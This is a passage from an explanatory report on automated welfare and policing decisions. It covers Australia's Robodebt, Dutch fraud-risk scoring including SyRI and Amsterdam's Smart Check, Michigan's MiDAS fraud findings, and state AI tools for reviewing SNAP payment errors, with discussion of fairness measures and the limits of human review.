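Staff doubts went no further than their managers. In *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt*, Mulgan (2024) blames the heads of in-house legal teams for failing to pass on concerns their own lawyers had raised. Compliance officers struggled with the online system too, but had instructions to send callers back to it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended reforms including "genuine and receptive consultation" with frontline staff and a better way for them to give feedback, which suggests that both had been lacking.

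In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz told Social Services in a draft opinion that the law did not permit averaging. The department neither acted on the draft nor had it finalised. Barnold Law's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the commission's account of these years, shows that the change came only after two recipients, Masterton and Amato, went to the Federal Court in 2019.

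In March 2019 government lawyers advised Human Services that averaging could not prove Masterton's debt. The department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case, but it also agreed to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's leading counsel. In September the Solicitor-General advised that an average could not establish a debt without evidence that the person's income was steady. In-house lawyers had said much the same nearly five years earlier. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on tax data alone, and eight days later it consented to a court declaration that Amato's debt was invalid.

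Litigation succeeded where the other checks had failed because the government could not treat a court's ruling on averaging as applying to only one person. By then, most of the harm had happened. According to the government's figures, about four-fifths of the reviews came after early 2017, when the commission thought the scheme's faults were already apparent.

### Why better software would not have fixed it

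Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017) reported Glenn's finding that the system was "capable of accurately calculating the debt". In a narrow sense this could be true. Software can divide annual income by 26 and apply the benefit formula without error, and a tester who compares its output with its specification will find nothing wrong. But the fault was in the specification, so Robodebt repeated the same error for anyone with uneven earnings whose payslips it did not have, whereas careless clerks make different errors in different cases.

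The system also had ordinary bugs. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared, or counted the same earnings twice because it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. Programmers can fix faults like these. The department paused the online system in early 2017 to make improvements, but then continued averaging income for almost three more years.

Even a more accurate model could not have distinguished the man from the woman in the example using only their records, which are identical. With more information, such as the fact that one of them was a student, a model might have estimated that a debt was unlikely, which would have helped officials decide whose payslips to request. But entitlement depended on what the person actually earned in each fortnight, and officials needed evidence such as payslips or employers' records to establish that. They had collected this evidence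 under the old system, but Human Services stopped doing so in most cases because the savings depended on using fewer staff.

### Was the computer incidental?

Robodebt can be read as a political failure in which the computer hardly mattered. The government wanted savings, and the social services minister, Scott Morrison, had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The royal commission, in findings quoted by Beach, described how pressure from that policy spread down through the departments. It faulted Morrison for taking the proposal to Cabinet without asking why the legal warning had disappeared. Mulgan puts much of the responsibility on senior public servants. Whiteford (2021) argues that Robodebt differs in important ways from policy failures studied earlier, and cites evidence that the government ignored signs of illegality as early as 2017.

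Murphy was more charitable in 2021 and preferred to assume a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy, but the royal commission had not yet made thousands of internal documents public.

The best evidence for the political reading is that officials also applied the same rule by hand. In 2015, before the online system existed, the department ran a manual version in which staff used tax data to raise a debt if the recipient did not reply, so unlawful averaging clearly did not require much technology. Later, when the online system proved a failure, the department hired large numbers of temporary workers to handle enquiries and kept the scheme going.

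But without automation, the government could have applied the rule to only a small fraction of the people it billed. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, officials would have needed more than 21 years to review 433,000 people once each. An officer who asked the employer for payment details, as the old procedure required, would also have caught the mistake in many of those cases. Political pressure explains why the government adopted a bad rule and defended it for so long. But the politics also depended partly on automation, because the forecast savings that attracted ministers to the scheme assumed that most reviews would need no staff.

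## Risk scores and who gets investigated: the Netherlands

Robodebt applied one rule to everyone and produced wrong results for people with uneven earnings. Agencies use fraud scores at an earlier stage, to choose whom to investigate, and errors in the scores can fall mostly on particular groups. Dutch authorities have scored welfare claimants this way for more than twenty years, and a parliamentary inquiry, a court and several journalists have examined the practice.

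### How a fraud score is built

Fraud-scoring models usually learn from old investigations. Amsterdam's Smart Check learned from 3,400 of them, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Developers also choose the features, the facts about an applicant that the model may use, such as assets or earlier benefit claims.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives Smart Check's cutoff as 0.56. Applications that scored higher went to investigators, who could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home.

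The old files are weak training data because investigators find errors only in the claims they check. Suppose two districts, North and South, have 10,000 claimants each, and 5% of the claims in each district contain an error. Officials distrust North, so they check 800 claims there and only 200 in South, and find 40 errors in North and 10 in South. If a developer treats unchecked claims as correct, the training data will show four times as many errors in North as in South.

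The agency now checks the 1,000 claims with the highest scores. If district is the only feature, all of them are in North, where officials find 50 errors. They find none in South because they no longer check claims there. This creates a feedback loop, in which the model's own selections produce results that seem to confirm it, and the next version will rate North as even riskier.

Training the model only on checked claims would solve the problem in this example, since 5% of checked claims in each district contain an error. It would not help if officials applied different standards in the two districts. If they counted a missing form as an error in North but overlooked it in South, they might record errors in 8% of the northern files, and the model would rate northern claimants as riskier only because officials were stricter there. To find out whether the districts have the same error rate,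 the agency would have to check a random sample from each by the same standard.

### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare for parents who work or study. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) puts the state's share at up to 96% for low-income families and about a third for high-income families. The tax authority's benefits office pays in advance and works out the correct amount later, so a poor family can receive a large sum that it may have to return.

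In April 2013, after a television programme about benefit fraud by people from Bulgaria, the tax authority's leaders decided to speed up work on a "risk classification model". Staff finished it, tested it and put it into use over a four-day weekend. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the full report of the Tweede Kamer's inquiry into fraud policy, found that the tax authority based the risk indicators on its staff's experience and never checked whether they were valid. Neither the authority nor Deloitte, the consulting firm it had hired to develop the model, assessed the effects on privacy.

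One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, although foreigners living legally in the country could also claim the benefit. Another was the age of the applicant's citizen service number, since an adult with a recent number had probably immigrated. Each indicator added points to a total. The office approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official. According to Amnesty International, the official got no information about why the score was high. Without that information, an official has a general reason to be suspicious but doesn't know what in particular to check.

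A separate rule, which the tax authority had borrowed from its sales-tax checks on businesses, selected anyone who claimed more than €20,000 a year. Among parents, the largest claims came from those with the lowest incomes, because the state paid most of their costs. According to agency figures from 2019, 82% of families in the group ranked riskiest had an income below €20,000, compared with 7% of the rest. In the same group, 87% of applicants were single, compared with 14% of the rest, and about 21% lacked Dutch nationality, compared with 4.5%.

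The minister responsible said that benefit levels partly explained this pattern, but that she could not rule out bias. The inquiry described a feedback loop in which the office repeatedly selected the same groups. Nobody can measure that loop, because the finance ministry supplied only two sets of training data and no results from the model's runs.

Officials often applied an all-or-nothing rule to mistakes. They reclaimed the whole benefit over a missing signature on the childcare contract or an incomplete payment of the parents' own contribution. For example, a family with a €12,000 childcare bill and €11,000 in benefit had to pay the remaining €1,000 itself. If it paid only €800, a proportionate correction would have cost it a few hundred euros at most, but under this rule it owed €11,000. If officials had labelled the parents as fraudsters and the debt was above €3,000, they also automatically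 recorded deliberate intent or gross negligence, and the parents lost the right to pay in instalments.

No exact count of the victims exists. The Pulitzer Center reports that the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, while Amnesty International counted 42,000 who had come forward by mid-2021. Some families lost their homes. The whole cabinet resigned in January 2021, and the state promised compensation.

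### What the model did and what the law did

The inquiry's evidence suggests that an algorithm played a smaller part in the scandal than the "leading role" described in Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The office demanded its first large repayments between 2008 and 2010, years before it had the algorithm, and by 2009 it was blocking payments on suspicion alone. Fraud teams also chose targets in other ways. After an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants.

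The official English summary of the Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), blames every branch of government. Parliament passed laws that erased the distinction between fraud and honest mistakes, and made individuals responsible for getting complicated rules right. Budget cuts led agencies to justify fraud work by the money it recovered, which gave them a reason to look for fraud where there was none. MPs and journalists pushed for a tougher line. The administrative courts knew how devastating the results were and still failed to protect people.

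The model therefore influenced whose mistakes the office found, while the law, as officials and judges applied it, determined how much those parents had to repay. If the office had picked files at random, it would have ruined different families. If it had used the same biased model but reclaimed only what parents really owed, foreign and poor parents would still have faced more checks than others, which would have been unjust but would seldom have ruined them. In a 2021 letter to parliament, a minister wrote that people whom the model ranked as most likely to have made an error were then more likely to face a large correction, because officials applied the rules too strictly.

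The number of wronged parents the model selected is still unknown, but the case that the model was discriminatory does not depend on it. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million over the benefits office's handling of nationality data and judged the model's use of nationality discriminatory.

### The SyRI judgment

A year before the cabinet fell, a court stopped another Dutch scoring system, SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), which let tax, welfare and municipal authorities pool their records to look for fraud. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021), the Information Bureau replaced names with codes, compared the combined records with a list of risk indicators, and restored the names in suspicious cases before sending them to the social affairs ministry. The government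 kept the indicators secret, even from parliament, because it feared that fraudsters would learn to avoid them.

The Tweede Kamer inquiry later published a points list from 2018. It gave welfare claimants 100 points for receiving rent benefit while owning property, which is a real contradiction. But it also gave 50 points for owning a vehicle without a driving licence, and 20 for paying tax on three or more dogs, on the theory that anyone who could afford the tax might have undeclared income. That year the benefits office agreed to supply two indicators based on its own risk scores for childcare and rent benefits, so those untested scores could have affected a second system.

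Six civil society groups, including a trade union and a privacy foundation, sued the state. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it, but found that the law did not strike a "fair balance" between that aim and the intrusion into private life.

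They gave several reasons. Nobody outside the government could verify how the system worked, and the state had no duty to tell people that it had processed their data or reported them as a risk. The law allowed 17 broad categories of data, which covered almost any personal information. The state had used SyRI only in poor neighbourhoods, which created a risk that the system would link fraud with low income or an immigrant background. The state also had not done a separate privacy assessment for each project.

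The court identified a risk of discrimination but did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone, and it did not examine how often the system was wrong. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude that the judgment offers little guidance on automated fraud detection in general. A government could answer most of the objections by disclosing its model, using less data and testing for bias, and Amsterdam was already building a system like this.

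### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam started designing Smart Check in 2019. More than half of the city's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing, and it hoped to investigate fewer applicants while catching a larger share of faulty applications. The city forecast savings of €2.4 million a year.

The designers left gender, nationality, age and postcodes out of the model's 15 features. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that essentially adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff can see what raised or lowered a score. The city also consulted academics, privacy officials and Deloitte. A council representing benefit recipients persuaded the city to drop some planned features, but then asked it to abandon the project, arguing that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

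In 2022 the city ran the model on recent applications and had experts re-examine those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. Nationality was not one of the model's inputs, so other features must have served as proxies for it. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

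Whether a model is fair depends on which errors one counts. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged people, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

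A non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong was far more likely to come under suspicion. But a flag was more reliable when it concerned a non-Dutch applicant, so by that measure the model was harder on Dutch citizens. Both statements are correct. The figures imply that experts considered 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones worth investigating, and when base rates differ like this, no imperfect method can equalise everything. The reason is a simple identity:

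false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × detection rate

If a model has a precision of 60% and a detection rate of 70% in both groups, and the groups' base rates are 60% and 47%, its false positive rates must be 70% and 41%. Equalising the false positive rates would make precision or detection differ between the groups. The base rates are uncertain because they come from officials' judgements, and the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

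Amsterdam chose to equalise the third measure in the table, so that each group would bear a similar burden of wrongful investigation. It reweighted the training data, making some old cases count more than others. Among applications worth investigating, it gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western ones, and among the others it did the reverse. This weakened the link the model had learned between faulty applications and the features that non-Western applicants tended to share. The gap in that measure almost vanished, but the difference between groups in how often flags were wrong grew, as did the model's bias against full-time parents, which nobody had tried to correct.

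The city then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. This time it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than foreigners. It also increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than the old process at finding applications that deserved one. The comparison with the old process is rough, because Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, while Pulitzer Center says a person also reviewed each application.

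The model flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. A higher cutoff would have reduced the excess flags. The reversal of the biases is harder to explain, and chance may have contributed. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean about 98 women were wrongly flagged. A gap of 18 people can easily arise by chance in groups of that size.

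In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". De Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year of testing but accepted that the city could not rule out that the model discriminated. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

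### Can such scoring be fair?

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, thinks the project was wrong from the start. He had warned that reweighting might help migrants overall but leave migrant women, or those in certain postcodes, worse off, and that such biases would be hard to detect. He also doubts that a government may use data about past behaviour to judge what a citizen will do. He would rather have an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

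Others who know the project well draw nearly the opposite conclusion. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on it, points out that stopping the model meant going back to caseworkers, whom the city had also found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asks why people hold software to a higher standard than officials when nobody had tried to correct the officials' bias systematically. On this view, the testing worked because the city found the fault in a small pilot and stopped the model before it could harm many people.

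The trade-off between measures of fairness does not settle this in de Zwart's favour. It applies to any imperfect way of choosing whom to investigate, including a caseworker's instinct, so it is not a reason to prefer the caseworker. His point about small subgroups is stronger. A city that tests 1,600 applications will never have enough migrant mothers in one postcode to measure how it treats them, though this is also true when caseworkers choose whom to investigate.

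The better argument for stopping Smart Check is that it brought no benefit and caused more investigations. A city might reasonably accept some unevenness from a tool that spared thousands of people an investigation. The pilot shows that a model can pass careful tests on old data and still fail in use, though not that every such model will.

Testing worked in Amsterdam, but few agencies have tested so thoroughly. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code designed to check whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam has repeatedly postponed a promised report on its caseworkers' biases, so the old process continues with faults the city has measured but not corrected.

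### An audit of a public employment agency

Testing a model alone can also miss unfairness in the process around it. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona Activa, a city employment agency. Its analysts search for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue and send shortlists to employers. People want to be shortlisted, whereas they don't want to be investigated for fraud, and those left off a shortlist may never know they were considered.

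The audit covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from 2017 to 2022. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, so someone checking only the overall result would have judged the system fair.

For two types of job, however, the ratio of women's to men's shortlisting rates fell below four-fifths, a common American benchmark for adverse impact. The agency shortlisted 7.4% of women and 9.5% of men for jobs paying between €15,000 and €24,000, and 9.0% of women and 11.9% of men for full-time jobs. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's labour force but did not appear in the records, although an age limit in the data could explain that.

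The gender gap in shortlisting shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, but by then the agency was shortlisting a much smaller share of all candidates. An audit of either year alone would have given a misleading picture of the other.

The records lacked candidates' qualifications and experience, so some of the gaps may reflect real differences between applicants. The auditors also could not tell how much the software contributed, because TalentClue did not disclose its matching method to them or to the agency, and the agency had kept no record of the keywords and filters its own analysts used.

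## Human review of automated findings: Michigan

Agencies that automate a decision usually promise that an official will check the result. Michigan is one of the few places where outsiders can see how well such a check worked, because the state re-examined tens of thousands of fraud findings in 2016 and 2017. A computer had made some of these findings alone, and staff had handled the rest.

The findings came from MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, which the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used from October 2013 to August 2015 to look for fraud in unemployment benefit claims. Around the time it introduced the program, the agency laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud, according to Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*. A consulting firm, CSG, had recommended automation to change the habits of employees who were "reluctant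 to render a determination of fraud", as quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020). Staff had thought the penalties too harsh, and Michigan automated partly to remove human judgement from the process.

### How MiDAS found fraud

Many cases began with a mismatch between a person's benefit record and the wages an employer had reported for the quarter. If the employer had not listed the pay week by week, MiDAS spread it evenly over all 13 weeks, much as Robodebt did with yearly income. Undark describes Kevin Grifka, who earned $9,407.13 in early 2015 before losing his job at the start of February. The agency claimed he had earned $723.62 in every week of the quarter, including those when he was out of work.

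Other cases concerned why a job had ended. When an employer reported that a worker had quit but the worker reported a layoff, the program treated the employer's account as correct, according to a lawyer who represented hundreds of the accused. One of his clients, Carmelita Colvin, needed almost six years to clear her name. At the hearing, her former employer admitted relying on second-hand accounts that she had quit.

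Under Michigan law, fraud requires an intentional falsehood, so a mismatch does not prove it. According to the court, MiDAS sent out a questionnaire to establish intent. The first question asked whether the person had intentionally given false information, and the second asked why they believed they were entitled to benefits, with eight possible answers. Three of those answers, including "I needed the money", produced a finding of fraud even if the person had answered no to the first question.

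Many people never saw the questionnaire. MiDAS searched claims up to six years old and posted its questions to online accounts that former claimants had little reason to check. The email alerting them did not mention fraud. Paper copies went to old addresses, even after the post office had returned earlier letters. People had 10 days to respond online or 14 by mail, and if they missed the deadline, MiDAS recorded that they had deliberately misled the agency.

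The remaining steps were automatic. The person had 30 days to appeal. After that, they owed the benefits, interest of 1% a month and, if the overpayment was $500 or more, a penalty of four times that amount. The state billed Patti Jo Cahoo, who later sued, for $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties. If people did not pay, the state seized their tax refunds and then part of their wages. Brian Russell, an electrician, learned of the accusation against him only after the state had taken $11,000 from his refund. He called the agency repeatedly. The state auditor found that about 90% of more than 260,000 calls to the agency in one month of 2014 went unanswered.

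### What the 93% figure measures

The agency's first review covered 22,427 fraud findings that it classed as fully automated. It upheld 1,462 and overturned 20,965, an error rate of 93% (Associated Press, 2017). The rate does not cover findings that staff had handled, which many later accounts miss. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* applies the 93% to all 60,000 or so findings, which would make about 56,000 of them wrong.

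The full review, which ended in August 2017, overturned fewer. According to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017), the agency reversed 85% of 40,195 findings that the computer had resolved and 44% of 22,589 that it had referred to an investigator. The different totals in circulation count different things:

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 20,965 | Automated findings overturned in the first review |
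| Nearly 40,000 | People whose findings the state had reversed by 2019 |
| 43,928 | Findings overturned in the full review |
| 49,910 | People whose findings the agency reviewed |
| 62,784 | Findings the agency reviewed |

The second row comes from the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). There are fewer people than findings because some people had more than one finding.

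If the first batch is part of the later total, the agency reversed only about 74% of the other 17,800 or so automated findings. This may be because it changed how it sorted them. In May 2017, the State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) described roughly 28,000 remaining cases as having some staff involvement, but by August the agency counted only 22,589 as referred to an investigator. Some cases that involved staff were probably counted as automated. Using a different definition from an earlier lawsuit, the agency estimated that only 14.8% of its findings were automated. Staff could carry out any stage except generating the questionnaire, so the number of automated findings depends on which stages count.

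A reversal also does not prove that the person was entitled to all the money. The reviewers overturned every finding that rested on an unanswered questionnaire, because failing to answer is not evidence of intent. Some of those people may have been overpaid through an honest mistake, and a few may have cheated. However, the full review excluded findings that people had appealed, so its total omits any errors that judges had already corrected.

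### What the staff added

The error rate was 44% for cases with human involvement and 85% for those left to the computer, but this comparison can't show that human involvement caused the difference, because the agency did not assign cases at random. If most cases with unanswered questionnaires stayed with the computer, the rule of overturning the findings in all such cases would by itself have raised the computer's error rate.

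Staff had been involved in about 9,900 fraud findings that the agency later withdrew. This happened partly because staff could make findings using the same decision rules as the software. An employee could click to record that no reply had arrived, and the rule then gave the same result as it did in the automated process. Suppose two independent checks each wrongly accuse 10% of honest people. If an accusation requires both checks to agree, only 1% of honest people are accused. If the second check repeats the first, the figure stays at 10%, however careful the second checker is.

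The re-examination was also human review, and it worked. Officials who had to find evidence of intent threw out 70% of the findings, including thousands that colleagues had handled. The results differed because these officials applied another standard, and because the agency was under pressure to look again from a class action, a congressman and the US Department of Labor. The agency had stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (Hector) reports that, under a 2017 settlement, claimants must get notice of an accusation and time to answer it. A separate class action, *Bauserman*, ended in a $20 million settlement in 2024.

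### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. Ugale (2026) argues in *Bias in the Loop* that fraud examiners who rely too heavily on a risk score are reacting to pressure in a predictable way, and that agencies should test both a tool's accuracy and how staff use it.

An official who receives 100 flags in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each, too little time to reach an employer by telephone. Agreeing with the computer takes one click, while disagreeing usually means writing down a reason and taking the blame if the claimant turns out to have committed fraud. Reviewers may also lack the information they need to check a flag. The Dutch officials who checked high-risk childcare claims could see that the score was high but not why.

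Reviewers who overrule the software selectively can make matters worse. They may dismiss a warning about someone who seems respectable but accept the same warning about someone who fits their idea of a fraudster.

Experiments on how common these failures are have had mixed results. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni, Charisi and colleagues, 2025), 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions. Some received advice from an AI system that discriminated, and others from one designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow the advice of either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

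Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for automation bias in the Netherlands and did not find it. Across three experiments, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, there was no significant difference in how far people followed the same advice from an algorithm and from a human expert. In the second experiment, participants followed advice from either source more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group. This effect did not appear in the third experiment, which used civil servants and took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. The researchers suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert. If so, agencies may not be able to count on the same alertness without a recent scandal.

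These decisions were hypothetical, but *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied real American bail decisions, in which judges could overrule an algorithm's recommendation. When they did, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of them did no better than chance. The other 10%, whose results an average would have hidden, beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, apparently because they used relevant information that it lacked.

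### Green's objection to review rules

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, thinks that rules requiring human review can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't supervise the algorithms as the policies require. He also argued that the policies make faulty or controversial systems look acceptable, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that official is easy to blame, although senior managers chose the system.

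Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, and produce evidence that its planned form of review works, before adopting one. The public would then have a chance to examine the agency's case and reject it.

Some reviewers do catch errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault made a screening tool display some wrong risk scores. Call screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They had spoken to the callers and could read the case history, so they had information about the family that did not depend on the score.

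This reply answers the claim that people can't supervise algorithms, but it doesn't refute most of Green's proposal. The hotline and MiDAS both involved humans, so a rule that required only human involvement would have allowed both. They differed in whether the reviewer had independent information and the freedom to act on it. An agency can test its own review by adding unmarked cases with known answers to the queue and counting how many errors its staff catch. Britain's welfare ministry already does something similar with requests for benefit advances, by hiding the risk score from staff and mixing in randomly chosen requests.

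### An AI reader for food aid

In 2026 a different Michigan department, Health and Human Services, told state senators that it had begun using AI to read applications for SNAP, the federal food-aid programme once called food stamps. The tool flags possible mistakes in a case before the state pays. It runs on Google's Vertex AI platform, according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). Blake, in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, calls it MiCARA, the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant, and says it combines AI with fixed rules.

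As designed, this arrangement is much safer than MiDAS. The tool makes no findings of fraud and imposes no penalties, and the department says eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision. The tool also addresses a shortage of reviews, since staff could review only a small number of cases by hand. The department's chief operating officer, David Knezek, told the senators the tool had done 17,500 reviews in three months.

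It is less clear how well MiCARA works. According to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments*, Knezek said that about 1,500 of the reviews had caught more than $150,000 in potential errors, or roughly $100 per review. Blake attributes the $150,000 to all 17,500 reviews, which would be less than $9 per review. Both figures are for potential errors, and the state has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a correct case. Knezek also told the senators that the tool could target cases "most likely for fraud", but most payment errors are honest mistakes, and MiDAS went wrong by treating honest mistakes as fraud.

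### The penalty for payment errors

Michigan adopted the tool as it prepared for a new federal penalty. Until now, the federal government has paid the whole cost of SNAP benefits, which was $95.8 billion in fiscal 2025. Under a July 2025 law, most states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of that cost from October 2027. A state will pay 5% of its benefits if its error rate is at least 6% but below 8%, 10% if the rate is at least 8% but below 10%, and 15% if it is 10% or more. The national rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.62%, according to USDA (2026), the agriculture department, which runs SNAP. Michigan's was 9.89%, which could cost the state about $300 million a year, according to *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families*, an analysis by CBPP, a think tank that wants the penalty repealed.

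The rate comes from an audited sample of households that received benefits:

payment error rate = (overpayments + underpayments) ÷ total benefits paid

The error rate adds overpayments and underpayments together and divides them by total payments. The anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) gives the example of a state that pays out $10 million in a month. It pays $200,000 to ineligible households, overpays eligible ones by $300,000 and underpays others by $100,000, so its error rate is 6%. Auditors ignore differences of $58 or less for eligible households. In fiscal 2025, overpayments accounted for 9.28 percentage points of the national rate and underpayments for 1.33.

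Like other improper-payment rates, this one leaves out families whom a state wrongly refuses altogether. USDA publishes a separate error rate for refusals, suspensions and terminations, which was 43.81% nationally and 49.83% in Michigan in fiscal 2024, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025). This measure also counts refusals in which the state broke a procedural rule, according to the agency's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*, so the figures do not mean that nearly half of refused families were eligible. They still suggest that states handle refusals badly, but the new penalty is not based on them.

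### Does the penalty favour wrongful refusals?

CBPP argues that states have an incentive to refuse eligible families, since paying one carries a risk for the state and refusing one carries none. But *Paying for Payment Errors* (Corinth 2026), a working paper from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, shows that enrolling a household lowers a state's error rate if the expected error, as a share of that household's benefit, is below the state's current rate.

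Suppose a state pays $100 million a year in benefits, with $9.9 million in errors. Its error rate is 9.9%, so it owes 10% of the cost, or $10 million. It is considering enrolling a group of eligible families who would receive $1 million in total. If the families live on steady pensions and the state expects to get 2% of their money wrong, enrolling them lowers its error rate to about 9.8%. If their hours change every week and it expects to get 25% wrong, enrolling them raises the rate to 10.05%. The state then owes 15% of the cost, or $15.15 million, which is over $5 million more than it owed before enrolling them.

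The formula therefore rewards a state for enrolling families whose circumstances are easy to prove and turning away eligible families whose circumstances are hard to prove. This most clearly hurts people with irregular earnings, whom Robodebt also hit hardest. Once a state has to pay a share of benefits, it also saves money on every household it refuses. The formula does encourage generosity in one respect, because an underpayment raises the error rate more than an overpayment of the same size. In Corinth's example, a state has a single household that should get $300. Paying it $400 gives an error rate of 25%, while paying it $200 gives 50%.

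It is less clear what states have done so far. The number of households on SNAP fell by 9.9% between June 2025 and April 2026. Corinth compared states by how much they stood to gain from cutting their error rates. Caseloads fell by 10.3% in the states with the strongest incentive, or 9.0% excluding Arizona. They fell by 7.0% in states with error rates already below 6%, and by 7.2% in states with rates above 13.33%, which can postpone the penalty if their rates stay that high. The differences were not statistically significant, and they disappeared when he weighted states by caseload. The result is weak evidence either way, because his method can't detect a reaction common to all states and the same law also tightened work requirements.

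Arizona's experience is worrying because its caseload fell by half after it laid off hundreds of eligibility workers and demanded more documents while trying to get its error rate below 6%. CBPP reports that, until a recent reversal, the state apparently refused applicants who could not prove who lived in their home, even when nothing suggested that they were lying. Arizona did this without AI, but an AI reader could produce the same result if caseworkers asked for another document after every flag. Some eligible families would fail to find the document and lose their benefits, and the state's error rate could fall as a result.

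Nevada, West Virginia and Florida have followed Michigan. Nevada spent about $1 million on software from SAS that gives each possible error a risk score, so workers can check the most likely ones first. Nevada's error rate was 6.22%, and CBPP estimates it could owe $50 million a year, so a slight improvement would repay the software's cost many times over. SAS says the system helped workers find $130,000 a month in overpayments in its first two months. Nevada says the system has caused no wrongful refusals or delays.

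West Virginia paid nearly $900,000 for the same product and expects it to be fully working by early 2027. That is too late to affect the first two years of the penalty, which depend on error rates up to September 2026. Like Michigan and Nevada, the state says the software will assist caseworkers, who will still make the decisions. Florida, which could owe about $900 million, has set aside $4 million for machine learning. Seven members of Congress objected that the technology was "relatively unproven".

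The states' assurances may well be true, but the error rate they are trying to lower can't confirm them. Nevada could test its claim by having someone who has not seen the risk scores decide again the cases of a random sample of households that lost benefits after a flag.

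## Face matching and crime prediction in policing

A wrong face match by police can put an innocent person in jail for months, while a wrong finding in a benefits office usually costs someone money. Police match faces in two ways. The first is a database search, in which software compares a picture of an unknown suspect, often a still from a security camera, with stored photographs of known people, such as booking photos or pictures from social media. The software returns the most similar faces, and an officer decides whether one of them is the suspect.

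In live scanning, cameras film a street and software compares every passing face with a watchlist of people the police want to find. If a face is similar enough to one on the list, the software alerts officers nearby. Officers can often clear up a false alert in minutes by looking at the person and checking their identification, whereas someone wrongly matched in a database search may live a thousand miles away and not learn of the match until they are arrested.

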